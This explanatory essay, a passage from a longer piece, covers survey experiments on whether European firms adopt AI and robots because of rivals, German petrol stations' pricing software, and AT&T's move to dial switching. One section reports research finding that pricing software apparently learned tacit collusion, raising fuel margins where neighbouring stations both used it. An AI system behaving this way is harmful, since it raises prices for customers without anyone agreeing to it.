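Two central banks have used experiments, rather than asking executives to explain themselves, to study how firms respond to rivals. They told some firms how many of their competitors had adopted a technology, told other firms nothing, and compared the two groups' plans. *The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with about 3,000 Italian firms, which the Bank of Italy ran as part of its annual business survey in spring 2025. *Innovation without borders?* (Baumann, Cullen and colleagues) reports a similar one with 3,316 firms in twelve euro area countries, which the European Central Bank (ECB) added to a regular survey of firms in late 2025. Both experiments measure plans to adopt or invest in robots and AI, but not whether anyone still checks what the systems decide.

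### How the experiments worked

The two experiments followed the same steps:

1. The researchers asked each firm what share of similar firms, in the same sector and of a similar size, had already adopted the technology.
2. They chose half of the firms at random and told them the actual share, as far as earlier survey answers could establish it.
3. They asked every firm, informed or not, what share of similar firms would adopt in the future.
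4. They asked every firm for its own plans. Italian firms answered whether they would be using predictive AI, generative AI and robots by 2027. In the ECB survey, firms gave the percentage of their total investment that they expected to spend on AI over the next twelve months.

To work out the actual shares, the Bank of Italy sorted the firms in its 2024 survey into 22 groups by sector and size. It told metal and engineering firms with at least 50 employees that the share among firms like them was 59%, and small textile and clothing firms that it was 16%. The ECB used 96 groups, some of them very small. Its figure for larger construction firms was 0% in Greece, based on three respondents, and 75% in Finland, based on eight. Some of the apparent errors in firms' beliefs may therefore be errors in the ECB's figures. This matters less for the experiment, because firms reacted to the number they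 heard, whether or not it was accurate.

The messages differed in two ways that affect the results. The Italian message gave a single figure for how many of a firm's peers used robots, AI or both, or had planned to by the end of 2024, without separating the two technologies. The ECB's message covered only AI and gave two figures, one for similar firms in the firm's own country and one for similar firms in Germany, France and Italy.

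Most firms underestimated their competitors' adoption. The typical Italian firm guessed that about 13% of similar firms used robots or AI. Italian firms' guesses were too low by 24.6 percentage points on average, and 93% were too low by at least 2.5 points. In the ECB experiment, firms underestimated adoption by an average of 14 points for domestic competitors and 7 points for those in the three large economies. A firm can feel pressure only from rivals it knows about. If fear of rivals was driving adoption in Italy, it was therefore affecting firms that thought most of their rivals had not yet started, though adoption by one well-known competitor may be enough to make a firm feel threatened.

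### Why chance had to decide who was informed

Among the Italian firms that received no information, those that expected more competitors to adopt were more likely to plan on using predictive AI, generative AI and robots themselves. Cullen and colleagues warn against relying on such correlations as evidence that rivals influence all three decisions, because the correlations are subject to the reflection problem described earlier.

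Baumann and colleagues use two imaginary firms to explain why they give information to firms at random. Both firms underestimate their competitors' investment in AI by 10 points. One hears nothing and keeps its estimate, while the other hears the actual figure, finds it credible, and now underestimates by only 2 points, so its expectation has risen by 8 points. If the informed firm also plans to put 6 points more of its investment into AI than the uninformed firm does, each extra point of expected adoption by competitors has raised its own plans by 6/8, or 0.75 points. Since chance decided which firm heard the figure, prior differences between the firms cannot explain the gap in their plans, at least on average over many such pairs.

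Few pairs of firms match exactly, so the researchers use two-stage least squares, which makes the same comparison across errors of every size. It first estimates how much the information changed firms' expectations, given how wrong they had been. It then estimates how much their plans changed with that shift in expectations, leaving out other reasons why one firm expects more adoption than another. In Italy, for each point by which a firm had underestimated its competitors' adoption, the information raised its forecast of their adoption by 0.339 points and its probability of planning to use robots by 0.242 points. Dividing 0.242 by 0.339 gives about 0.71, close to the published estimate of 0.704. This estimates the reaction slope, with the most weight on firms that had been badly wrong and were willing to change their minds.

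Every informed firm in the ECB experiment heard both the domestic and the foreign figure, but firms had misjudged the two by different amounts, so the experiment could still estimate separate slopes for domestic and foreign competitors. For example, a Spanish firm that was right about Germany, France and Italy but had guessed far too low for Spain learned something new only about Spain.

About 95% of firms in the Italian experiment filled in the questionnaire online or on a downloaded form, so those shown the actual figure could go back and correct their guess. Some evidently did, because informed firms' guesses cluster suspiciously around the figure they were about to receive. Cullen and colleagues therefore replaced every firm's guess with a prediction based on its sector, size, exports, use of technology and other characteristics, estimated from uninformed firms only. The predictions account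 for 28% of the variation in guesses. Such rough measurement normally makes an effect look smaller than it is, but it doesn't affect the simple comparison between informed and uninformed firms. The ECB's interviewers, by contrast, worked mainly by telephone, and the average first guess about domestic competitors was almost identical in the two groups, at 16.0% and 15.8%.

### What firms planned after hearing the figures

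Italian firms that were told what their competitors were doing expected 27.4% of them to be using robots or AI by 2027, compared with 19.3% among firms that were not told. Of the informed firms, 44.3% planned to use robots themselves, compared with 37.6% of the others. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, 6.7 points, about three times in a hundred. The difference was larger, at 11.2 points, among the half of firms that had underestimated their competitors most.

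Plans for AI hardly changed. The information raised the share of firms planning to use predictive AI by 2.1 percentage points and lowered the share planning to use generative AI by 0.2 points, and both differences could easily be due to chance. The slopes were 0.020 for predictive AI and 0.066 for generative AI, compared with 0.704 for robots. But these estimates are imprecise, and the data are compatible with effects of up to 7.4 points on predictive AI, which would be larger than the effect found for robots, and up to 5.1 points on generative AI. A clear result for robots and an unclear one for AI don't establish that firms treat the two differently.

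Cullen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference, if it is real. Around half of the uninformed firms already intended to use AI by 2027, which left less room for an increase. Robots are also an established technology that most users rely on heavily, while most firms with AI are still experimenting. News that competitors have robots may therefore seem more urgent. The wording of the message could be a third reason, because a metal manufacturer told that 59% of its peers use robots or AI may well assume that most of them have robots.

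In the ECB experiment, informed firms did change their plans for AI. They expected to put 10.13% of their investment into it, compared with 8.33% for uninformed firms. For each percentage point a firm added to its estimate of the share of domestic competitors investing in AI, it raised its own planned AI share by 0.570 points, for example from 8.33% to about 8.9%. The corresponding estimate for competitors in Germany, France and Italy was −0.224 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

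The Bank of Italy asked firms whether they would use AI at all, while the ECB asked how much they would spend on it, which may be why the two experiments seem to disagree about AI. When Baumann and colleagues repeated their analysis for whether a firm planned to invest anything in AI, the slope was 0.544, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. About three quarters of uninformed firms already planned to spend something, so most of the measured response came from firms deciding to spend more.

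The response also came almost entirely from firms already using AI. The information raised these firms' planned AI share by 0.175 points for each point by which they had underestimated domestic competitors. Among the 1,005 firms that didn't use AI, the increase was 0.022 points, again indistinguishable from zero. The information also barely changed what these non-users expected of their competitors, so they might have reacted if they had taken it more seriously. But neither experiment gives clear evidence that news about rivals leads a firm with no plans for AI to adopt it.

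All of these results are stated plans, which firms don't have to carry out. An executive who has just heard that his firm is behind may promise to catch up only because that sounds better. Cullen and colleagues consider this unlikely, because a respondent trying to make a good impression would presumably have promised more AI as well as more robots. That argument doesn't apply to the ECB experiment, where the message and the plans were both about AI. But firms in that experiment responded to the domestic figure and not to the foreign one, which is reassuring because an executive who only wanted to look modern could have responded to either.

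### Fear of falling behind, or evidence that the technology works

The competition channel and the learning channel could each explain these responses, and Baumann and colleagues put both into a model of how much a firm should invest. For a single country, it reduces to

k = (1 − λ) × E[ω] + λ × E[K]

Here k is the firm's own investment, ω is the underlying return on the technology, and K is what other firms invest. The firm knows neither ω nor K for certain, so E denotes its expectation of each. The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly other firms' investment affects the firm's own return from investing. News that more competitors have adopted the technology raises E[K] (the competition channel) and may also raise E[ω] (the learning channel).

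Different combinations of λ and learning about the technology produce the same slope. If λ is 0.57 and the firm learns nothing about the technology, its investment rises by 0.57 for each unit increase in E[K]. The slope is also 0.57 if λ is 0, so that other firms' investment has no effect on the firm's return, and each unit increase in E[K] raises its estimate of ω by 0.57. If λ is 0.3 and the estimate rises by 0.39, the slope is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.39, or about 0.57. Estimating the slope more precisely would not show which combination is right.

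Both teams therefore looked for cases where the fear of falling behind should be weaker, and they treat a monopolist as the limiting case. A water company that is the only supplier in its city loses no customers when water companies elsewhere invest in AI, but it can still conclude from their investment that AI is probably useful to water companies. If it responds, the reason must be learning or some other motive unrelated to competition. In more competitive markets, firms should also respond out of fear, so the response should be larger.

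Neither survey identified true monopolists, so the researchers compared firms that probably face more competition with firms that probably face less. The table gives the slopes for planned robot use in Italy and for the planned AI share of investment in the ECB experiment, with standard errors in brackets. The true value probably lies within about two standard errors of the estimate.

| Experiment | Comparison | Slope where domestic rivalry should be stronger | Slope where it should be weaker |
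|---|---|---|---|
| Cullen and colleagues | Less or more concentrated sectors | 0.567 (0.309) | 0.734 (0.268) |
| Cullen and colleagues | Lower or higher markups | 0.494 (0.306) | 0.704 (0.288) |
| Cullen and colleagues | Smaller or larger market share | 0.929 (0.329) | 0.358 (0.264) |
| Baumann and colleagues | Less or more concentrated markets | 0.803 (0.397) | 0.418 (0.177) |
| Baumann and colleagues | Lower or higher sales | 0.835 (0.403) | 0.430 (0.174) |
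| Baumann and colleagues | Sectors whose output is hard or easy to trade across borders | 0.680 (0.256) | 0.465 (0.268) |
| Baumann and colleagues | Lower or higher share of exports in sales | 0.710 (0.286) | 0.490 (0.204) |

In the ECB experiment, all four comparisons go in the direction we would expect if firms feared their rivals. The Italian results are mixed, and none of the differences is statistically significant. Firms with a small share of their market responded more, as expected, but so did firms in concentrated sectors and firms with high markups, which charge well above their costs. Cullen and colleagues conclude that learning must play some part, because firms that should face little competition respond too. UCLA Anderson Review's *What Sparks Tech Adoption?*, a summary of the Italian study for general readers, suggests that fear of falling behind was a strong motive for spending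 on robots. It also reports that firms with high markups, which tend to have few direct competitors, were the most likely to respond.

The evidence for the ECB pattern is weaker than it looks in the table. Economists use the F-statistic to judge whether information moved beliefs enough for this method to work, and they usually want it to be at least 10. It was 2.57 for firms in less concentrated markets, and the other three comparisons each include a group with a value below 5. Baumann and colleagues advise caution about these estimates.

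For each point by which firms had underestimated their domestic competitors, the information raised their planned AI share by nearly the same amount in less concentrated markets (0.144 points) as in more concentrated ones (0.135 points). The domestic figure's effect on their beliefs about rivals differed much more, at 0.171 points in less concentrated markets and 0.331 in more concentrated ones. Dividing the changes in plans by the changes in beliefs therefore gives different slopes, about 0.8 and 0.4. Firms in less concentrated markets may be more sensitive to what they expect of their rivals, but the change in beliefs is so small and uncertain that chance could easily produce the same gap.

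Concentration is also a poor measure of rivalry. Cullen and colleagues calculated it for eleven broad sectors, one of which covers all of trade, so it puts a village grocer and an importer of machine tools in the same market. Baumann and colleagues used finer groups, but these still may not match the markets in which firms compete. Even in a well-defined market, concentration can be high where competition is strong, since two supermarket chains in one town can compete harder than fifty plumbers who have more work than they can handle.

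The figures on foreign firms provide another test, since a firm can learn from distant firms without being threatened by them. Firms in the ECB experiment did not respond to these figures, so they seem to have learned little from them. That doesn't settle whether competition explains the response to domestic figures, because firms may learn more from domestic firms, whose choices are more relevant to them. Domestic firms work under the same laws, in the same language and with similar customers. Baumann and colleagues point out that competition and learning both predict a stronger response to domestic firms.

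If fear of rivals explained the results, exporters, which compete with foreign firms, should respond to news about them. But the foreign slope was −0.184 for firms with an above-median export share and −0.097 for firms in sectors whose output is easy to trade, and neither is distinguishable from zero. This counts somewhat against that explanation. It isn't decisive, because the average firm in the sample earns only 17% of its sales from exports, and its foreign rivals may not be in Germany, France or Italy.

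Cullen and colleagues describe an experiment by Menkhoff (2025) that gave German firms information about the productivity gains from AI and about adoption rates in their industry. The information raised both the firms' opinion of AI's potential and their adoption of it. The learning channel predicts a higher opinion of AI, but a firm can think better of AI and also fear its rivals. Cullen and colleagues also cite Abebe and colleagues (2025), who studied investment in management training among Ethiopian firms and found that the firms did not feel threatened by competition.

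A future experiment could separate learning from fear more directly by first giving every firm good evidence of how much businesses like its own have earned from AI. Firms would then learn less from news about competitors, so any remaining response to that news would more probably come from fear.

### What the slopes imply about compulsion

Even if competition caused all of the domestic response, that would not show that rivals force firms to adopt AI against their wishes. The slope reflects L − G, but whether a firm is forced depends on b, its own net benefit. The ECB results mostly concern firms that already use AI and plan to spend more on it, which firms with a positive b might also do.

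The result for Italian robots is more informative because it concerns whether a firm will use the technology at all. The information led about 7 in 100 firms to plan on using robots when they otherwise would not have. If they did so purely out of fear of their rivals, their b was negative and they were compelled. But they may have learned that robots were more useful than they had thought. Some may also have intended to buy robots in 2029 and moved the date forward, which would change their answer about 2027 without showing that they didn't want robots. Of the 38 in 100 that planned to use robots without being given any information, some may want them for their own sake while others already fear their rivals, and the experiment cannot separate the two groups.

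The model in the ECB paper shows how little a positive slope reveals about what firms would prefer. In its single-country form, a firm's profit is

profit = [(1 − λ)ω + λK] × k − k²/2

where the last term is the cost of investing. When other firms invest more, K rises, and so does the profit of any firm that invests. This could happen if wider use of AI produces more trained staff and better software for everyone. Each firm in the model invests more when it expects others to do so, and is also glad that they do. Under competitive compulsion, a firm would invest more for the opposite reason, because its rivals' investment hurts it and investing limits the damage. The two situations can have exactly the same slope, but firms in the first would oppose an agreement to hold back and firms in the second might welcome one.

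The lack of a significant slope for AI in Italy doesn't refute compulsion either, because firms in a prisoner's dilemma wouldn't respond to news about their rivals. There may also have been a moderate response that the survey was too small to detect.

The results are even further removed from human review. The ECB's definition of AI includes text mining, image recognition, chatbots and the automation of routine office work. A firm that raises its AI budget from 8% to 10% of its investment could spend the extra money on replacing the clerk who checks invoices or on software that helps her find mistakes. A robot that welds car doors takes over physical work, usually without removing anyone's power to overrule a decision. Firms told that competitors had bought AI also weren't told whether those competitors still check its output, so they learned nothing about whether it is safe or necessary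 to stop checking.

The slopes can't be used to calculate how far a change in a few firms would spread through an industry, because the calculation requires a firm's adoption and its rivals' adoption to be measured as the same quantity. If they were, and each firm's adoption rose by 0.570 for every unit of adoption by the others, an initial increase would be multiplied by 1 / (1 − 0.570), or about 2.3, once all the firms had reacted to one another. With the Italian slope for robots, the multiplier would be 3.4. Cullen and colleagues suggest that a modest initial increase in adoption could have large effects in this way, and they may be right.

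In the ECB experiment, the slope relates the share of a firm's investment budget that it spends on AI to the share of its competitors that invest in AI at all. If every firm in an industry that already invests in AI raised its AI spending from 8% to 10% of its investment, the share of firms investing in AI would not change, so by this measure firms would have nothing further to react to. The Italian slope relates a firm's own use of robots to its competitors' use of robots or AI. A firm that already has a chatbot counts as an adopter, so buying its first robot doesn't change the number of adopters its competitors face.

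Both papers report only what firms intended to do. The public registration of the Italian trial, *An Experiment on AI Adoption* (Cullen, 2025), sets out plans to survey the firms again after about twelve months, ask what they had adopted, and link their answers to employment records. The researchers registered these plans in June 2025, after analysing the first round of answers, so the registration commits them to a follow-up but doesn't show that they had decided beforehand to examine robots and AI separately. The Italian paper's February 2026 revision still describes the follow-up as a possibility, and adds that customs and tax records might reveal whether informed firms later bought from robot makers. Baumann and colleagues report no data on what firms in their experiment later invested.

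## Local monopolies and pricing software at German petrol stations

Neither central bank could identify true monopolists. About 2,100 German petrol stations come closer to being monopolists, because each is the only station in its postcode. Software that sets prices automatically became widely available in Germany in 2017, and stations with and without local competitors began to use it. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, found that the software raised margins (the pump price minus tax and the wholesale price of petrol) only at stations with a local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it.

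The study measures adoption of pricing software, which is closer to removing human review than buying a chatbot is. Clark and Ershov, two of its four authors, report in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023) that developers say a large majority of customers let the software run without human intervention. The developers have an obvious interest in saying their product needs no supervision. The researchers could not observe whether a manager at any particular station still checked prices before they took effect.

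### How the researchers identified adopters

Firms rarely disclose how they set prices (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2022, *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets*), but German petrol stations must report every price change to a federal monitoring unit within a minute. An earlier draft of the study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021), uses these records for 16,027 stations from 2016 to 2018 to infer which ones had adopted pricing software.

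The researchers looked for sudden changes ("structural breaks") in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it followed its nearest competitor. For each behaviour, they tested every week in the middle 70% of the period and chose the week with the clearest break. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of the three behaviours had breaks within four weeks of each other. This produced 3,323 adopters, more than half of them in the spring or summer of 2017. According to Clark and Ershov, the version accepted for publication replaces the size of price changes with responses to crude oil prices and to local weather. It classifies about 20% of stations as adopters.

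Breaks were so common that the method depends almost entirely on their timing. In the 2021 draft, 12,919 of 13,022 stations had a significant break in how often they changed prices, and 11,603 of 12,974 had one in the size of the changes. If the two breaks had occurred independently and at random over the roughly 110 weeks tested, about 8% of stations, or around 900, would have had both within four weeks of each other. The researchers found 2,465 such stations. Most of these matches are probably not coincidences, but a sizeable minority could be.

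There is also some doubt about who sold the software. A German trade magazine advertised a product from the Danish company a2i Systems in 2017, and the researchers chose their measures partly to match a2i's description of it. But a2i told them it had never been active in Germany. Other companies sold similar software, and one of them, Kalibrate, had contracts with German petrol brands, so stations may still have used such software.

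### Why the brand's headquarters matters

A simple comparison shows no effect on a station's average margins when it adopts pricing software. But adopters differ from other stations in ways that could hide an effect. For example, an owner might buy the software because a discount competitor is about to open across the road, and the competitor would then lower margins while the software raised them.

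The researchers therefore used an instrument, something that makes a station more likely to adopt the software but is otherwise unconnected to its margins. They chose the decision of the brand's headquarters to support adoption, because headquarters can negotiate with software companies, train staff and subsidise equipment. A headquarters that supports the software across hundreds of stations is presumably not reacting to a competitor opening beside one of them. The researchers couldn't observe these decisions either, so they used the share of the brand's other stations that had adopted as a proxy. When that share was 10 percentage points higher, a station was about 6.5 percentage points more likely to adopt.

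The weakness of this method is that its estimate of the software's effect may include the effects of other changes a headquarters makes at the same time, such as a decision to stop fighting price wars. As a check, the researchers replaced a station's own brand with a different one and found no effect, which suggests that they were not just measuring a general trend. When they used local broadband quality as the instrument, the estimated rise in margins was 5.1 cents per litre, compared with 0.8 cents in the main analysis. The average margin was about 8.3 cents, so the larger figure is hard to believe.

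Assad and colleagues regard their estimates as lower bounds because wrongly labelled stations usually dilute an effect, but random labelling errors can exaggerate an effect estimated with an instrument. Suppose that the instrument, support from headquarters, raises adoption by 10 percentage points and average margins by 0.1 cents, so the effect is 1 cent per adopter. If labelling errors make the increase in adoption look like 5 points, the same calculation gives 2 cents.

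### What happened to margins

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a 2020 working paper by Assad, Clark and colleagues, estimated that margins rose 9% for stations that adopted pricing software outside monopoly markets, and 28% in two-station markets where both adopted it. Later versions gave larger estimates for markets where every station adopted it.

| Version | Rise in adopters' margins | Rise where all local stations adopted |
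|---|---|---|
| Assad and colleagues, 2020 working paper | 9%, non-monopoly markets only | 28%, two-station markets |
| Assad and colleagues, 2021 draft | 9% for all adopters; 11% for those with a local competitor | 38%, two-station markets |
| Accepted version, as summarised by Clark and Ershov | About 15% for all adopters | Almost 40%, markets with two or three stations |

The difference between monopolies and other stations is less certain than the headline result suggests. In the 2021 draft, adoption raised margins by 0.9 cents per litre at stations with a competitor in their postcode, with a standard error of 0.2. For monopolies the estimate was 0.3 cents with a standard error of 0.5, so their true gain could be zero or the same as the other stations' gain. When the researchers defined a monopoly as a station with no competitor within a kilometre, monopolies gained 0.7 cents and the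 others 0.9. They prefer the postcode definition because many rural stations have a competitor just over a kilometre away. But about 470 of the 2,323 stations they class as postcode monopolies have a competitor within a kilometre, presumably across a postcode boundary.

The results for two-station markets are stronger. When only one station adopted pricing software, the market's average margin did not change significantly. When both adopted it, the average margin rose by 3.2 cents per litre and the average price by 4 cents, which adds €2 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank. Most of the increase came more than a year after both had adopted the software.

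The researchers' explanation is that the software learned not to compete. Normally a station that cuts its price attracts drivers until its competitor notices. Where both stations had adopted the software, each became 18 percentage points more likely to match the other's price cut within five minutes, with no similar change for price increases. The station that was usually more expensive also stopped undercutting the cheaper one. If a competitor matches every cut almost at once, a station gains little from cutting its price, so both can keep prices high without any agreement.

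The increase has other possible explanations. Only about 100 markets had two adopters, so a few unusual towns could affect the result. Under a stricter definition of adoption, requiring breaks in both petrol and diesel prices, about 30 such markets remained and the increase was no longer statistically significant. Headquarters may also have changed their pricing strategy in other ways, which would show up most clearly where both local brands had done so. According to the 2021 draft, a2i's published description of its software seems closer to a system that learns only from competitors' past behaviour. In theory, such a system cannot learn to collude if it maximises only immediate profit, but the description suggests that a2i's software also looks ahead.

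### Did the sheltered stations adopt as often?

Adoption rates matter more than margins for judging whether stations were forced to adopt pricing software or preferred to. A sheltered actor's choice shows the sign of b, so the relevant comparison is between the share of monopoly stations that adopted and the share of other stations that did. Neither the 2021 draft nor Clark and Ershov's summary reports these rates.

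The closest substitute is the 2021 draft's analysis of which stations went on to adopt in 2017 or 2018. Each additional competitor in a station's postcode raised the probability of adoption by 0.3 percentage points, an estimate only weakly distinguishable from zero. If that relationship holds down to no competitors, a monopoly was about 1 point less likely to adopt than a station with three competitors. Overall, about one station in five adopted, so local competition appears to have made little difference.

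The true difference may be smaller still. The researchers could measure how quickly a station followed a competitor's price changes only if the competitor was within a kilometre, so isolated stations had one fewer way to qualify as adopters. About a quarter of adopters seem to have qualified only because of this measure. Comparing raw adoption rates would therefore overstate how much competition mattered.

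Of nearly 1,300 two-station markets, about 780 had no adopter, 390 had one and 100 had two. A station therefore adopted in about 34% of cases where its competitor did, and in about 20% of cases where its competitor did not. Neighbours may have been reacting to each other, but the reflection problem applies here too, because stations in the same town share customers and broadband. Some stations may also have looked like adopters only because they were following a neighbour that changed its prices more often.

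### A local monopoly can belong to a national competitor

Even if monopoly stations adopted pricing software as often as other stations, this wouldn't prove that they preferred to let software set their prices. The largest brand in the data has 2,417 stations. If its headquarters bought the software for fear of losing customers to Shell in Hamburg and then installed it everywhere, a village station with no competitor for miles would start pricing automatically too. That station would look like a sheltered actor with a positive b, although headquarters made the decision out of fear of a rival.

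Whether a station is really sheltered from competition therefore depends on who decides to adopt the software. Headquarters offer support, but station owners often pay part of the cost. When Mobil introduced contactless payment in the United States in 1997, station owners had to buy pumps costing up to $17,000 each and received a $1,000 rebate per pump. By the end of 2018, no more than 40% of the stations in any of Germany's five largest brands used the pricing software, which suggests that headquarters did not simply impose it. The data don't show which stations belong to the brand and which to independent franchisees.

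The study's method makes this problem worse. The instrument works only because headquarters influence their stations, and the more they do, the less we can learn from a monopoly station's adoption about what a sheltered owner would choose. About 11% of stations have no brand and make their own decisions, but the main estimates exclude them because they have no sister stations from which to calculate the instrument. Comparing adoption rates between independent stations with and without a nearby competitor would be a better test of b. A national monopoly, such as AT&T when it dominated American telephone service, largely avoids the difficulty because the company making the decision is itself sheltered from competition.

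### When both rivals gain by delegating

The two-station results suggest a third possibility besides compulsion and voluntary preference, which is that competition weakens when both firms remove human review. The model of human review assumed that the effects of rivalry cancel out when both do so, leaving each with b. If competition is weaker between two pricing systems than between two managers, each firm also earns a profit of J at its customers' expense, for a total of b + J.

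Suppose that b is −1, J is 3, and delegation by only one firm has no effect on either firm's payoff beyond b. A firm that delegates alone gets −1, so it keeps review if its rival does. If both delegate, each gets +2. The firms would rather both remove review than both keep it, so they aren't compelled to remove it. But each would keep review if it had no rival, so removal isn't a voluntary preference either. In the questionnaire proposed earlier, such a firm would answer that it wants everyone to remove review but would keep it if it had no competitors. A firm can give these answers without wanting to hurt its competitors or misunderstanding the question.

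The German margins partly fit this picture. When a station's only local competitor adopted the software and the station did not, its margin did not fall significantly, so these figures show no sign of the loss, L, that would force it to adopt too. But the study has no data on sales, and a station can lose customers while its margin per litre stays the same.

Most stations probably didn't adopt pricing software to raise joint profits. In about 390 two-station markets, only one station adopted it. Where both did, margins took about a year to rise clearly, so few owners could have known about the gain in 2017. Owners may have wanted to save time or follow demand more closely. But once margins had risen, both stations had a reason to keep the software and to oppose any rule that put people back in charge of prices.

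Harrington (2024), in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement to Adopt a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm*, models competitors that can buy pricing software from the same developer. Adopting the software can be profitable even if no competitor adopts it, because it responds better to changes in demand. In the model, adopters' average prices rise with the number of adopters only if the firms have coordinated their decisions to adopt. If each firm decides independently, the developer has no reason to design software that raises average prices. Harrington discloses that a defendant in a lawsuit over hotel pricing software hired him after he had begun the study.

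By this test, the German pattern would point to coordination, since margins rose only where all the local stations had adopted pricing software. But the test assumes that a single developer fixes a pricing rule in advance. Assad and colleagues don't know whether neighbouring stations used the same software, and they think the systems learned over time to keep prices high. They also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the companies involved.

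Harrington also cites a study of American rental housing by Calder-Wang and Kim, which found both kinds of effect. Buildings with pricing software raised rents more in booms and cut them more in busts than other buildings, as one would expect if the software followed demand better. But where more buildings used the software, rents could rise at all buildings, including those without it. A landlord who still sets rents himself may then earn more because his competitors have delegated pricing, rather than being forced to delegate it too.

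## Automation at AT&T when it had little competition

Unlike the German petrol brands, AT&T, the dominant American telephone company for most of the 20th century, was largely sheltered from rivals nationwide. Almon Strowger invented mechanical call switching in 1889. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919, and replaced its last local switchboard, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in June 1978.

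Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, ask why AT&T automated and why it took so long. Their evidence is about automating a task, not removing human review. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), a working paper with the same title last revised in 2023, describes the company records and data they used.

AT&T had faced serious competition earlier. The original telephone patents expired in 1894, thousands of independent companies entered the market, and by 1907 AT&T's share of American telephones had fallen to 51%. It then bought many independents and refused to connect others to its network. A settlement with the Department of Justice in 1913 effectively made it a regulated monopoly. AT&T therefore kept its operators while competition was strongest and began replacing them after competition weakened. We would expect the reverse if rivals had forced it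 to automate. But the machines also improved over those years, so the order of events alone is only weak evidence.

### What the operators did

Operators did much more than connect calls. In a large exchange, one operator answered the caller and usually passed the call to a second, who rang the other party. The first operator also timed the call and wrote the billing ticket, handling 200 to 300 calls an hour at busy times. Other operators looked up numbers, built long-distance connections or helped callers who had given a wrong number.

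*Goodbye, Operator* (Price, 2019) describes a more personal service in the industry's early decades. An operator knew her 50 to 100 assigned customers by name. If someone didn't answer, she might try to find them around town, or take a message and deliver it later. She also made wake-up calls and sent for the police or a doctor.

Managers in the Bell System, as AT&T and its regional companies were known, thought machines could not match this flexibility. They also objected that dialling made customers do work that operators had done. An earlier draft of the AT&T study, *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2022), quotes the company's doubts about leaving subscribers in control of a complicated system "without the supervision of a skilled operator".

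Early trials supported these doubts. A few dozen Bell exchanges bought a small automatic system in the early 1900s, with poor results, and a larger system developed in 1903 offered no significant savings over operators. Machines did not match operators for speed and accuracy until the following decade. In 1917, AT&T began advising its regional companies to install them in large cities with several exchanges, where its engineers expected to need 70% to 80% fewer operators.

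### Why the machines paid in large cities first

The number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of subscribers. With n subscribers there are n(n − 1)/2 possible connections, so 45,000 subscribers can make more than a billion. In a large city, operators had to learn more exchange names and route calls through more switchboards, so AT&T needed more operators per subscriber as it grew. A 1930 internal memo warned that, if growth continued, within a few years AT&T would need most of the young women it considered suitable for the job.

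To replace operators, AT&T also had to change much of its telephone system. Telephone numbers in large cities consisted of an exchange name and four digits, so subscribers could not dial them until AT&T added letters to the dial. The company needed new telephones, directories, billing methods and sometimes buildings, and it had to teach the public to dial.

Feigenbaum and Gross use a model of a monopolist to show how such connections can delay automation. Switching is involved in each of the firm's other activities, and leaving aside a factor for the number of activities, the unit cost of each is

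cost = 1 − ½α(s + a) − β (if s = a)

Here s is 1 if the firm has automated switching and 0 if it hasn't, and a is defined the same way for the other activity. Automating either activity saves ½α, and using the same technology for both, manual or automatic, saves a further β. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, the cost is 0.80 with no automation, 0.85 with only switching automated, and 0.50 with both automated. At these costs, a monopolist would not automate switching alone, and would automate both only if the saving covered the cost of all the equipment. Its own net benefit from automating, b, can therefore stay negative for decades and turn positive as equipment improves or the market grows.

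To test whether market size explains which cities converted first, the researchers and their assistants searched more than 26,000 newspaper pages from 1917 to 1940 for reports of cutovers, when local service changed from operators to dialling. They added AT&T's list for larger cities and matched the dates to census records. Their main sample has 2,992 cities, of which 332 had at least one cutover before the April 1940 census.

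| City's rank by population in 1910 | Share with at least some dial service by 1940 |
|---|---|
| 1 to 50 | 98% |
| 51 to 100 | 79% |
| 101 to 500 | 31% |
| All others | 7% |

A regression that compares cities within the same state gives a coefficient of 0.134 on the logarithm of adult population. Doubling a city's adult population is therefore associated with a rise of 0.134 × ln 2, or about 9 percentage points, in the probability of conversion by 1940, although the paper's text gives 12.5%. The estimate may be somewhat too high, because towns without digitised newspapers could be counted as unconverted, and such towns are probably small. But AT&T's own advice to start with large cities also supports a link between city size and conversion.

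The regression contains no measure of local competition. Comparing similar cities with and without an independent telephone company would show whether rivals led AT&T to automate sooner. Feigenbaum and Gross call the effect of that competition an unanswered question in their 2022 draft.

### The independents moved first

The independents are the closest available comparison, since they competed with Bell and adopted automatic switching long before it did. The first automatic exchange opened in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892. More than 70 others followed in the ten years after 1896, according to *History of the Automatic Telephone System the First 20 Years*. According to Price, around 300,000 subscribers had automatic service in 1910, all of them customers of independents. Purple Motes' *upgrading U.S. telephone network technology* (2010), a blog post that draws on the historian Kenneth Lipartito,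 gives about 400,000 automatic lines among the independents in 1915 and none at Bell.

| Year | AT&T's share of US telephones, nearest census | Automatic switching |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 58% (1912) | About 300,000 subscribers, all with independents |
| 1915 | 63% (1917) | About 400,000 independent lines, none at Bell |
| 1920 | 66% (1922) | 2% of Bell telephones |
| 1930 | 79% (1932) | 32% of Bell telephones |
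| 1940 | 79% (1937) | 60% of Bell telephones |

The two groups served different places, which weakens this as evidence that competition speeds up automation. The independents worked mainly in small towns and rural areas, where a company could hardly afford to pay an operator to work through the night for a handful of calls. A machine let it offer service around the clock. Even a company with no rival would have this reason to automate, and many independents had no rival in their own area.

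Price adds that the electromechanical equipment of the time cost more per customer as a network grew, which favoured small companies. This seems to contradict the finding that machines were profitable in large markets, but the two claims probably concern different periods and different alternatives. Early equipment could replace a lone night operator in a village, but machines did not outperform a room of specialists in Chicago until the late 1910s.

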